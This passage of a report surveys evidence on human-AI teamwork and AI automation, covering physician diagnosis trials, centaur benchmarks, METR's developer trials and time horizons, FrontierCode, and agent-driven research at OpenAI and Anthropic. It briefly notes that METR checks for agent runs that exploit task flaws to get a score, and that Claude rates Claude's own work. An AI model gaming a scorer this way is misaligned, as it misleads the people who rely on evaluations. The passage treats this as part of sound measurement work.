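The trial's estimate of the difference GPT-4 made ranges from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 8. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that this rules out a large improvement but does not prove that GPT-4 made no difference. The score for GPT-4 alone is also less certain than it looks, because it comes from three runs on the same six cases. Its estimated lead over the physicians working without it ranges from 2 to 30 points.

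Nobody knows why the physicians gained so little. Goh and colleagues suggest that prompting mattered. The researchers had spent several rounds refining the prompt for GPT-4 working alone, while the physicians wrote their own, and 16 of the 25 in the GPT-4 group had used such a chatbot less than once a month or never. The physicians may also have stuck to their first impressions and dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them, which would mean a low value of a in the formula above. The trial tested neither explanation. The scoring may have favored GPT-4 too, since it gave points for every relevant finding listed, and language models easily produce thorough written answers.

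GPT-4 did help physicians with questions that often had no single right answer. In a companion trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians decided how to manage five patients' care, and those with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it. This fits the split between decisions and open-ended work in the 2024 meta-analysis, but two trials are too few to establish that split for medicine.

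Later systems have widened the gap between AI and physicians. In April 2026, researchers at Harvard Medical School and Boston's Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center reported in *Science* that an OpenAI reasoning model matched and often outperformed doctors. The tests included real emergency department cases, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026).

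Microsoft published a larger comparison in *Science* in October. Its system, MAI-DxO, coordinates several AI "doctors" that propose diagnoses, debate them and check one another's reasoning. Instead of receiving the whole case at once, it asks questions and orders tests step by step, weighing what each test would reveal against its cost. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

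The physicians' score depends a good deal on the help they had. Park (2026), reporting for the Korean news site iNews24, gives 22% for physicians without references on the same 304 hard cases, so textbooks and internet searches added 14 points. In the first version of the test, which King and Nori (2025) announced in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, the system scored up to 85%. The physicians in that version, who could not use search engines or textbooks or consult colleagues (The Stack, *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*), scored about 20%. Park also reports TechCrunch's criticism that even the newer baseline is lower than what a good hospital could achieve, because specialists or whole teams would normally handle cases this difficult.

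The published comparison includes results for physicians (H) and for MAI-DxO (A), but not for physicians working with MAI-DxO (T). It therefore can't show whether a physician would improve the system's diagnoses or make them worse.

The override calculation suggests that a physician would find it difficult to improve on the system's diagnoses. If their errors were independent, only the physician would be right in about 6% of the hard cases, and only the system in about 53%. A physician who rightly kept their own diagnosis in half of the 6% would have to accept the system's in more than 94% of the 53% for the two together to do better than the system alone. For the emergency cases, the required rate is about 89%. The task would be easier for a specialist, or for a physician who could examine the patient and tell the system what the written case leaves out.

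The case for removing physicians is weaker than these percentages make it look. *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that MAI-DxO worked on simulated cases and that the evaluation did not establish what would happen to patients. Goh and colleagues similarly caution that GPT-4 scored 92% on cases whose facts clinicians had already selected and summarised, whereas a real diagnosis depends on someone interviewing the patient and collecting the right data. Microsoft is working with Beth Israel Deaconess on a study with real patients, which could measure what the existing comparisons leave out.

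### Tasks selected because AI fails them

A benchmark can make human-AI pairs look much better than AI alone if its designers choose tasks that favor pairs. Luo, Ni and colleagues (2026) openly chose such tasks for *CentaurEval* because they wanted to measure what people contribute to programming when the AI cannot finish a task alone.

They made ordinary programming problems hard for AI by adding vague requirements, technical diagrams, old code with little documentation and rules specific to a business. They also added repetitive work and unfamiliar software components so that a person would struggle to finish by hand within the hour. A problem entered the benchmark only if a widely used AI model solved at most 5% of its trial versions and every other leading model they tested solved at most 10%.

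Forty-five students and recent graduates who regularly used coding agents then attempted four tasks each, two alone and two with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant.

| Who did the work | Tasks passed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone (Claude Sonnet 4) | 0.67% | 0.23–1.94% |
| People alone | 18.89% | 12.1–28.2% |
| People with AI | 31.11% | 22.5–41.3% |

This is complementarity by the definition used here, but the selection rule guaranteed most of it. Luo and colleagues had removed the problems the AI could solve, so its near-zero score is almost no evidence of how often AI needs help with programming in general. Someone could just as easily build a benchmark from tasks that AI always completes and find that people add nothing.

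The difference between people with and without the AI is more informative, although the repetitive work gave the AI an advantage there too. With the AI, the pass rate rose from about 7% to 23% on the hardest tasks, but only from 37% to 43% on the easiest. The AI helped with strategy as well as typing speed. About half of the participants said they had switched to a fundamentally different approach that it suggested, and 12 of the 15 best performers had relied on it in this way.

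### The best worker is not always the best helper

*CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the strongest model is always the best assistant, using seven realistic work tasks. If it is, testing models alone would be enough to choose one for a team. In one mode, each model did the task itself. In the other, it wrote guidance for a weaker model, the same one for every assistant, which then did the task. A panel of AI judges compared the finished work without knowing who had produced it.

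On five of the seven tasks, the model that did the work best was not the best assistant to a weaker model. On three tasks, the weaker model did better without guidance than with guidance from any of the assistants, and only one assistant improved the weaker model's work on average. One possible reason is that a strong model describes an approach that a weaker one cannot carry out.

The "worker" in CentaurBench is a model, not a person. A person can ignore poor guidance or ask what it means, and often knows things about the job that the assistant doesn't. The assistants could send only written guidance, so the test resembles the one-way advice that worked poorly in Riedl and Weidmann's comparison. CentaurBench shows that one model can be better than another at a task but worse at helping with it, but the assistants might rank differently with human workers.

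Riedl and Weidmann's data from real people offer some support. GPT-4o alone was 32 points more accurate than Llama-3.1-8B, but it raised people's accuracy by only 8 points more (24 points versus 16), and the uncertainty ranges of those two gains overlap. The difference between the models' scores when working alone therefore greatly overstated how much more GPT-4o helped people, though GPT-4o was still probably the better choice.

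### The case for testing pairs, and how fast the results age

In *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, Haupt and Brynjolfsson argue that researchers should test people and AI together much more often, in what they call centaur evaluations. Their main reason is that benchmarks influence what developers build. If developers compete on how well a model does a job without people, they will build models that replace people, even where a model designed to work with them would be more useful. Haupt and Brynjolfsson also argue that tests without people can't directly measure whether an AI is helpful or whether a user can understand and check its output. Their third argument is that models soon get near-perfect scores on exam-style benchmarks, which then stop distinguishing between them, while joint tasks can be harder and more realistic.

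A centaur evaluation has to specify who takes part, what the person and the AI can see and do, and how to score the result. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game* describes the outcome with a function borrowed from economics:

Y = f(K, L)

Here Y is the quality of the work, K is the amount of computing the AI uses and L is the number of minutes a person spends. Setting L to zero gives the AI alone, and setting K to zero gives the person alone. The function also shows the value of each extra minute of human time. Suppose an agent alone completes 80% of its tasks, ten minutes of a person's help raises that to 88%, and another ten minutes raises it to 89%. An employer may well find the first ten minutes worth paying for, but probably not the second ten. A single score for the pair would not show this difference.

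The argument about incentives depends on the baselines. A developer could raise the score of a human-AI pair just by making the AI better at working alone and encouraging the person to defer to it. Rewarding the pair's score would then promote automation while appearing to promote collaboration. Only the gap between the pair and the AI alone shows that the person contributed anything, and most of the experiments in *AutoAnalysis* did not measure that gap.

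Complementarity occurs in some settings. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) cites work by Woelfle and colleagues in which people with AI judged the quality of systematic reviews with 89–96% accuracy, better than either alone. Emami and colleagues suspect that researchers would find more cases if they looked harder, because experiments with people are expensive and the field's incentives favour work on autonomous systems.

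The strongest practical objection to these experiments is that they are expensive to repeat, so their results go out of date quickly. A developer can rerun an automated benchmark on a new model almost at once. A test with people needs new participants, since anyone who has already seen the tasks has an unfair advantage, and the model may be obsolete by the time the results are published. Goh and colleagues collected their data in 2023 and published in October 2024. CentaurEval appeared in 2026 but used models available in July 2025, and did not include GPT-5. The AI agents that assembled *AutoAnalysis* ran partly on GPT-6 Astra, a far newer model than those in many of the experiments it summarises.

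Luo and colleagues accept that the need for a person is "model-relative", meaning that a task that requires one today may not require one next year. They think repeating the benchmark would show how quickly the need disappears. That works only if someone also pays to repeat the human half of the test. Simulated users would make this cheaper, but the Stanford lab warns of a large gap between simulated and real people. The same doubt applies to the model that stands in for a worker in CentaurBench.

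The objection applies more to particular scores than to general patterns. The 76% for physicians with GPT-4 is a poor guide to what a physician could do with a system from late 2026. But pairs did worse on average than the better of the two alone in experiments with both older AI and generative AI, and those two sets of studies barely overlap. The arithmetic of overriding an AI is also the same for any model, and it implies that a person who only chooses between two answers will find it harder to help as the AI improves. Tests of pairs will probably stay useful for longest where the person does something else, such as dividing the work or supplying information the AI lacks. The idea has begun to appear in benchmarks of paid work, including *UpBench* (2025), which draws on freelance jobs.

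## Software engineering

Programmers have handed work to AI in stages. Early coding assistants finished the line a programmer was typing. By 2025, an agent inside a code editor could search a project's files, change them, run commands and fix its own errors. A year later, some developers were running several agents at once and doing other work while they waited.

The person's job has shifted from writing code towards describing the work and reviewing the result. In most projects, the formal review begins when a contributor, human or AI, proposes a change in a "pull request". A maintainer, who is responsible for the project, then asks for corrections, rejects the change or merges it into the shared code. An agent that can only open pull requests is not acting autonomously, even if it works alone for a day, because nothing it writes reaches users until somebody merges it.

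To judge Amodei's claim that software is in its "centaur phase", it helps to know how much faster programmers work with AI and how much work an agent can finish alone to a standard a maintainer would accept. Researchers have mostly measured these separately.

### Are programmers faster with AI?

Most early experiments found that AI saved programmers a lot of time, but many of the experiments used artificial exercises. In one, developers wrote a very basic web server, which resembles much of the code that models learn from. Others counted lines of code or pull requests, which can rise without anyone getting more done.

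*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) instead reports a trial on real work, run by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects were large, with about 1.1 million lines of code each, and had strict standards. The developers listed 246 tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, which took two hours on average. For each task, a simulated coin flip determined whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

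Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still thought it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts had also expected AI to save time, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine learning researchers 38%.

Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of screen recordings and examined 20 possible causes of the slowdown. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and nothing clear about the other nine. Many of the likely causes were specific to the setting, so the trial was not good evidence that AI slowed programmers in general, and its tools are now out of date. Its lasting contribution was to show a gap of almost 40 percentage points between developers' estimates of how AI affected their speed and the measured effect. That gap matters to anyone who relies on programmers' own reports of how much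 AI helps them.

METR began a larger experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. The estimates published in February (METR, 2026) were more favourable to AI than those from the first trial, but they could not rule out zero effect for either the returning developers or the new ones.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
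|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 (16 developers) | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
| Follow-up, returning developers (10) | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| Follow-up, new developers (47) | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

METR considered the new estimates unreliable, mainly because the experiment required people to do half their tasks without AI and many no longer wanted to. Some refused to take part, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Of those who took part, 30–50% told METR they held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Another finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

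Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand, and that AI saves 5% of the time on eight of them and 90% on the other two. AI would save 22 of the 100 hours, or 22%. If the developer withholds from the experiment the two tasks on which AI helps most, the measured saving is only 5%.

Running several agents at once also made task times hard to measure, because a developer who starts an agent on one task and works on another while waiting can't easily say how long either took. METR concluded that its estimates were probably a lower limit on the benefit, and that developers in early 2026 were likely getting more from AI than those in early 2025. That seems right, but the refusals are weaker evidence of speed than they first appear. They show that developers strongly preferred working with AI, but the participants in the first trial were also convinced that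 it was saving them time.

METR has since tried a design in which nobody has to give up AI. In a small pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), all participants tried to speed up the same program, which fine-tunes a model. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and counted only the hours each person was active. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot compares one AI with another, so it can't show how much time either saves over working by hand. It also covers a single task with an easily measured result, the kind of work that suits agents best.

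None of these experiments measured an agent working alone, so they can test for augmentation but not for complementarity. METR uses a different method to measure what agents do alone.

### How METR measures an agent's time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, at which an AI succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It works as follows:

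1. METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with written instructions and a program that scores the result. The set in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, has 228 tasks. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours.
2. Professionals attempt the tasks against the clock. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives very slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average does. For times of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours.
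3. An agent attempts each task several times, typically six to eight, and METR records how often it succeeds. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent got its score by exploiting a flaw in the task.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's success rate from the length of the task, and reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is a logistic one. If p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, then

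ln(p / (1 − p)) = s × log₂(h / t).

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. On the right, h is the 50% time horizon and s is the slope, which sets how much the odds fall each time the task doubles in length. When t equals h, the right side is zero and the chance of success is 50%.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a results page that METR updates, addresses some misreadings of the term "time horizon". A two-hour horizon does not mean that an agent works for two hours, since agents that succeed usually finish several times faster than people. It also does not mean that the agent has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes on METR's earlier task set. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and had mixed results on the rest.

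The human times also come from people who are new to the task, like newly hired contractors, and someone who knows the code well needs less time. This makes the 2025 slowdown less surprising, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about one hour by this measure, while the developers in the trial chose two-hour tasks in code they had known for years.

### The rise, and the end of the scale

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
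|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 1 hour | 32 minutes–1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 12 hours | 5–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (2026) | at least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours |

The first four figures use the January 2026 task set and predate METR's March 2026 correction, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The interval for Opus 4.6 comes from Understanding AI, which also quotes METR's David Rein saying that the measurement is extremely noisy. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives the figures for Mythos Preview, which METR tested in March.

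From 2019 to 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. Measured on the newer tasks, it has doubled about every 131 days since 2023.

METR now warns that any measurement above 16 hours is unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. To find the task length at which an agent fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the agent fails. None of its tasks takes more than 30 hours, and only 31 take eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. Opus 4.6 was already close to the top of the scale. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, it solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably.

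Newer models have made the problem worse. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release in June and could not establish an upper limit on the model's ability. The model still sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success to pursue.

In November, METR published new results in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adding more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially but that models were weaker at work that required judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff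 found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model intensively on code because a program can check the answer automatically, but a choice of research direction is much harder to check this way.

### What the 50% figure hides

An agent that fails half the time is a poor candidate for working unsupervised. Task lengths on the curve fall quickly at higher success rates. As an illustration, assume a 50% horizon of 16 hours and log-odds of success that fall by 0.6 each time the task length doubles. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.3, so the task must be 2.3 doublings shorter than 16 hours, or about 3.2 hours.

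| Chance of success | Doublings below the 50% horizon | Task length |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 16 hours |
| 80% | 2.3 | 3.2 hours |
| 90% | 3.7 | 1.3 hours |
| 99% | 7.7 | 5 minutes |

The 80% row is realistic because its horizons are about a fifth as long as those at 50%, as the original time-horizon paper also found. METR measured GPT-5's horizon as 25 minutes at 80% and two hours and 17 minutes at 50%, a ratio of between five and six, according to a forum post by tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*.

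The gap was wider for Opus 4.6, with a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of little more than one, but much of the difference may come from the shape of the fitted curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that a logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. Agents occasionally fail those tasks, which flattens the fitted curve. When METR redid the calculation as if Opus 4.6 had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, its 80% horizon almost doubled, to just over two hours. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered record was strictly better.

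The five-minute figure in the last row is an extrapolation. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The evidence is therefore weakest at the high reliability levels that matter most for leaving an agent alone.

An AI that succeeds only half the time can still be worth paying for if somebody checks its work. In the earlier cost example, using such an AI under supervision cut the cost of the job by a quarter. So a company can sensibly delegate long tasks to AI well before it can stop reviewing the results.

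### How much to trust the curve

The task lengths are uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of the estimates made without timings fall within a factor of four. Because of this noise, METR has probably overestimated the lengths of the longest tasks, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. Correcting for this might lower those horizons by around 30%, though METR could not rule out any reduction between 0% and 60%.

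The choice of tasks matters even more, often changing the horizon by a factor of two in either direction. If METR leaves out the small share of tasks that are public, the horizon of Opus 4.6 drops from 12 hours to about seven. METR suspects that this is because the model is good at the optimisation problems among the public tasks. Training on those tasks could also have explained the drop, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on them.

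In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) question whether equal steps on the time-horizon scale mean equal progress. METR's curve assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and estimated the relationship from the results of 26 models. They found that difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes, but rises fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This weakens the evidence for rapid progress just after GPT-4 more than the evidence for recent progress, because recent horizons are longer than 30 minutes. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

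A more basic objection is that METR's tasks are cleaner than most jobs, because they are self-contained and a program checks whether the agent succeeded. METR itself says that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole, and that horizons probably differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated horizons with data on real work inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The comparison is rough, because the extrapolated horizons are reconstructed from a different index of AI capability, not measured by METR. But METR's caveats would lead one to expect a large gap.

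The time horizon can also underestimate what agents can do. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* points to agents that have written a web browser or a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than expected from the agents' measured horizons. These projects had unusually precise specifications, which again suggests that the clarity of a task matters as much as its length.

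How much these errors matter depends on how the horizon estimate is used. If horizons double every 131 days, a twofold error shifts a forecast by little more than four months. Even a 33-fold gap, about five doublings, shifts it by less than two years, provided that performance on real work improves at the same pace. Naam argues that it does not, and that the gap is growing. For a manager deciding whether an agent can do a particular job today, a twofold error is large and a 33-fold error makes the estimate useless.

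### Would a maintainer merge it?

A code change can pass every test and still not be good enough to merge, because tests check only the behaviour someone thought to test, while a maintainer also has to maintain the code afterwards. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) at Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, present a benchmark based on whether a maintainer would merge a change. More than 20 maintainers of well-known open-source projects wrote the tasks, spending over 40 hours on each, and defined what they would require before merging a solution.

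One of their examples shows the difference. A project's maintainer wanted all its warnings to go through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning, then printed the remaining lines directly, as the old code had. A user would see the same text either way. But if somebody later changed the function to send warnings to a file, the first line would go to the file and the rest would still appear on the screen. The maintainer had required correct use of the function before merging, so the solution failed.

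The grading uses ordinary tests to check whether the code works, other programs to check whether the agent changed more than it needed to, and a language model to assess qualities such as style and readability. The agent's own tests must fail on the original, faulty code, since a test that passes both before and after a repair has not detected the fault. Some criteria are "blockers", which a maintainer would insist on. A solution that misses any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score depends on how many of the criteria it satisfies.

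In June 2026, Opus 4.8 led with 51.8% on FrontierCode's full set of 150 tasks but scored only 13.4% on the hardest 50. By October, newer models had improved enough for Cognition to release a harder version, *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026). Its reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average than those in version 1.1, and its criteria put more weight on thoroughness. For example, if the instructions describe a bug in one part of the program and a similar part nearby has the same bug, the agent should find and fix that one too.

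Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% on the new version and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%. The next-highest score was 28.6%, from Grok 4.7. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the highest score in its comparison.

That figure is not the share of changes a maintainer would merge. The share that meets every blocker is at least as high as the score, and probably higher, because failed solutions score zero and successful ones can score less than 100%. People might not get full marks either. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project had merged, partly because Cognition's audits kept finding subtle faults in the originals. But meeting every blocker may not be enough for a merge, since blockers cover only what the maintainer thought of when writing the task, and a real reviewer may notice something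 else.

### What reviewers still do

Much of a reviewer's work is supplying what the instructions left out. Cognition finds that models struggle to infer what a user wants, respect unstated constraints and foresee a change's long-term consequences. A reviewer might know that the project already has a function for the job, or that a customer depends on behaviour that looks like a bug. Reviewers also decide whether a change is worth having, which tests of the code can't determine.

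Agents can help check code. During one of Cognition's automated audits, an agent found a security hole in a project's existing code. People reviewed the finding to make sure it was sound before Cognition reported it to the maintainers.

A project's owner could take the last step to autonomous action in software today by letting an agent merge its own changes. But agents are not yet reliable enough on the properties that tests do not cover. Some bad changes pass the tests, so somebody has to read every passing change to find them, and reading for design takes much longer than running tests. Owners can reasonably skip that reading first where tests cover nearly everything that matters and a bad change is easy to undo. Code that moves money or deletes data will need a human reviewer for longer.

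## AI research at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic use agents to help build their next models, and in autumn 2026 both published measurements of how much of this work the agents do. Much of the work is programming, but it also includes planning experiments, monitoring training runs and interpreting results. One researcher may direct several agents at once.

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warns in *When AI Builds AI* that existing evidence is not good enough to measure or forecast the automation of AI research, and that it comes almost entirely from what companies choose to release.

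### One person and several agents

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that completes clearly specified research tasks under a person's direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which would also work under human supervision. The definition of an intern leaves the choice of task to a person and sets no required success rate, so a system that often fails could still qualify.

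By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for a total of 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. OpenAI counts a workday as eight hours, so this is about 25 hours of agent time per human workday. Before June, the agents' total running time had been less than the human total.

OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work, using a list from the research group Epoch AI that divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January, agents mostly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August they were doing more of every type of work, notably technical help and monitoring training runs. Attendance fell at several teams' office hours for researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them.

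High-level planning remained a minimal share of the agents' output, partly because OpenAI measured output in tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. Choosing an experiment may take one sentence, while the code for it takes thousands of lines. But Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, found a similar division of labour. People made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. Claude also did more work per instruction when the person knew more about the subject.

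People also kept correcting the agents. Over the six months before OpenAI's September report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

### How often agents succeed without help

In November, OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026) looked at where agents' performance is still uneven. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention.

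| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates varied widely by type of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help 79% of the time when monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time when writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users. One plausible reason is that monitoring often means recognising familiar problems, while the code for serving models has to fit into a large system where small inefficiencies are expensive.

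At the prices in the earlier example, a supervised agent that succeeds 46% of the time would cut the cost of a $100 job to $79, while one that succeeds 25% of the time would save nothing.

These success rates are harder to interpret than a test score because real research tasks have no answer key. For the September report, OpenAI used an AI agent to classify how tasks had turned out and estimated each task's difficulty from the time a person would need. It counted only tasks whose real outcome it could establish and left out those the agent could not classify confidently. If 40 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 20 clearly fail and 40 are uncertain, the reported success rate would be 67%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 80%. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, so the November percentages are not directly comparable with September's.

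OpenAI also cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they assign to agents. This could change the average success rate even if the agents stayed the same. Suppose, for example, that researchers delegate only monitoring, where agents succeed 79% of the time, and serving code, where they succeed 25% of the time. If they delegate equal numbers of each, the average is 52%. If monitoring rises to 80% of the tasks, the average rises to 68%. Conversely, if researchers come to trust their agents and give them harder work, the average can fall even as the agents improve.

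A change in the mix of tasks probably doesn't explain the whole rise since March. Success at least doubled in both length bands, and METR's time horizons, which come from a fixed set of tasks, also grew quickly. But the published averages don't show how much of the rise came from better agents.

### What it means for Claude to lead

Anthropic instead estimates how much of its AI research and development work its model Claude "led". It puts that share at 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. According to the Chinese technology site IT Home (2026), Anthropic used a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI has no involvement, to AL5, where the AI needs no human involvement. "Led" corresponds to AL4, where the AI can do most of a task from a high-level prompt while people only supervise. Claude had not reached AL5 in any of the work measured, but more than 90% of the work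 was at the level of collaboration or above.

To make the estimate, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into 378 detailed categories within a larger hierarchy. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned the level.

The ratings came from the same family of models whose work they describe. A separate evaluator helps catch careless errors, but two versions of Claude may share a misconception about what counts as supervision or overlook the same kind of human help. These shared errors could bias the ratings in either direction. An outside group could test for this bias by having people rate a random sample of the same tasks.

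The jump from under 1% to 26% may also make the change in daily work look more sudden than it was. Suppose the AI's share of many tasks rises from 45% to 55%, and an evaluator counts a task as AI-led once the AI does more than half of it. All of those tasks would start to be counted as AI-led at about the same time, after a fairly modest change in each.

Anthropic's estimate is hard to compare with OpenAI's 46% because OpenAI counted successful tasks in which nobody intervened, while Anthropic estimated how people and AI usually divide the work. Claude can "lead" a task even if a supervisor corrects it twice, and an agent can finish a task unaided even in a field where people still do most of the work.

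### Why agent hours are not research progress

Agent-workdays measure running time, so an hour counts the same whether the agent solves a problem, repeats another agent's work or pursues a misunderstanding. A figure of 3.1 agent-workdays is therefore not necessarily equivalent to three additional researchers, though it may sound that way, as Jungco (2026) notes in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. The measure can also understate an agent's work, since an agent may finish in one hour what takes a person a day.

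Spending on agents is also an imperfect measure of activity. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher's daily use was worth $2,400 in October, 62% more than in September. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI says such increases can come from more activity, but also from a switch to more expensive models or from changes in the models and their scaffolds.

Even useful agent work may speed up research by much less than the hours suggest, because some parts of the research still have to wait for people or computers. If agents do a share f of the work s times faster, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

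1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

If agents do 80% of the work ten times faster, the whole project goes only about 3.6 times faster. Even if the agents took no time, the remaining 20% would limit the gain to a factor of five. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. OpenAI likewise says that as automation advances, the tasks that are hardest to automate take up more of researchers' time and become the bottleneck. Computing power is another limit. The number of experiments per OpenAI experimenter reached a record in August, but the company also had much more computing power than in 2025, so agents may account for only part of the increase.

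A better test is whether the models themselves improve faster. METR spent 11 weeks examining this at Anthropic, with access to internal performance data, staffing figures and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

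METR's estimate of AI R&D acceleration at Anthropic ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's staff had found most informative. The estimate is also weak evidence about messier work, because much of it rests on tasks with clear answers.

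Still, a doubling is a large effect, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year. But the effect is far smaller than one might expect from the growth in agent activity. Sizov (2026) reported for the Ukrainian site InternetUA that by August, over 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at the same time.

In answer to a hypothetical survey question, the median OpenAI researcher would give up 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff to keep their AI agents. That is a strong preference, but researchers may overestimate how much agents help. Developers in METR's 2025 trial believed that AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking both the extent of automation and its effects, including whether people's ability to oversee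 the research keeps up with its speed.

### Fermat's Last Theorem: agents with a reliable checker

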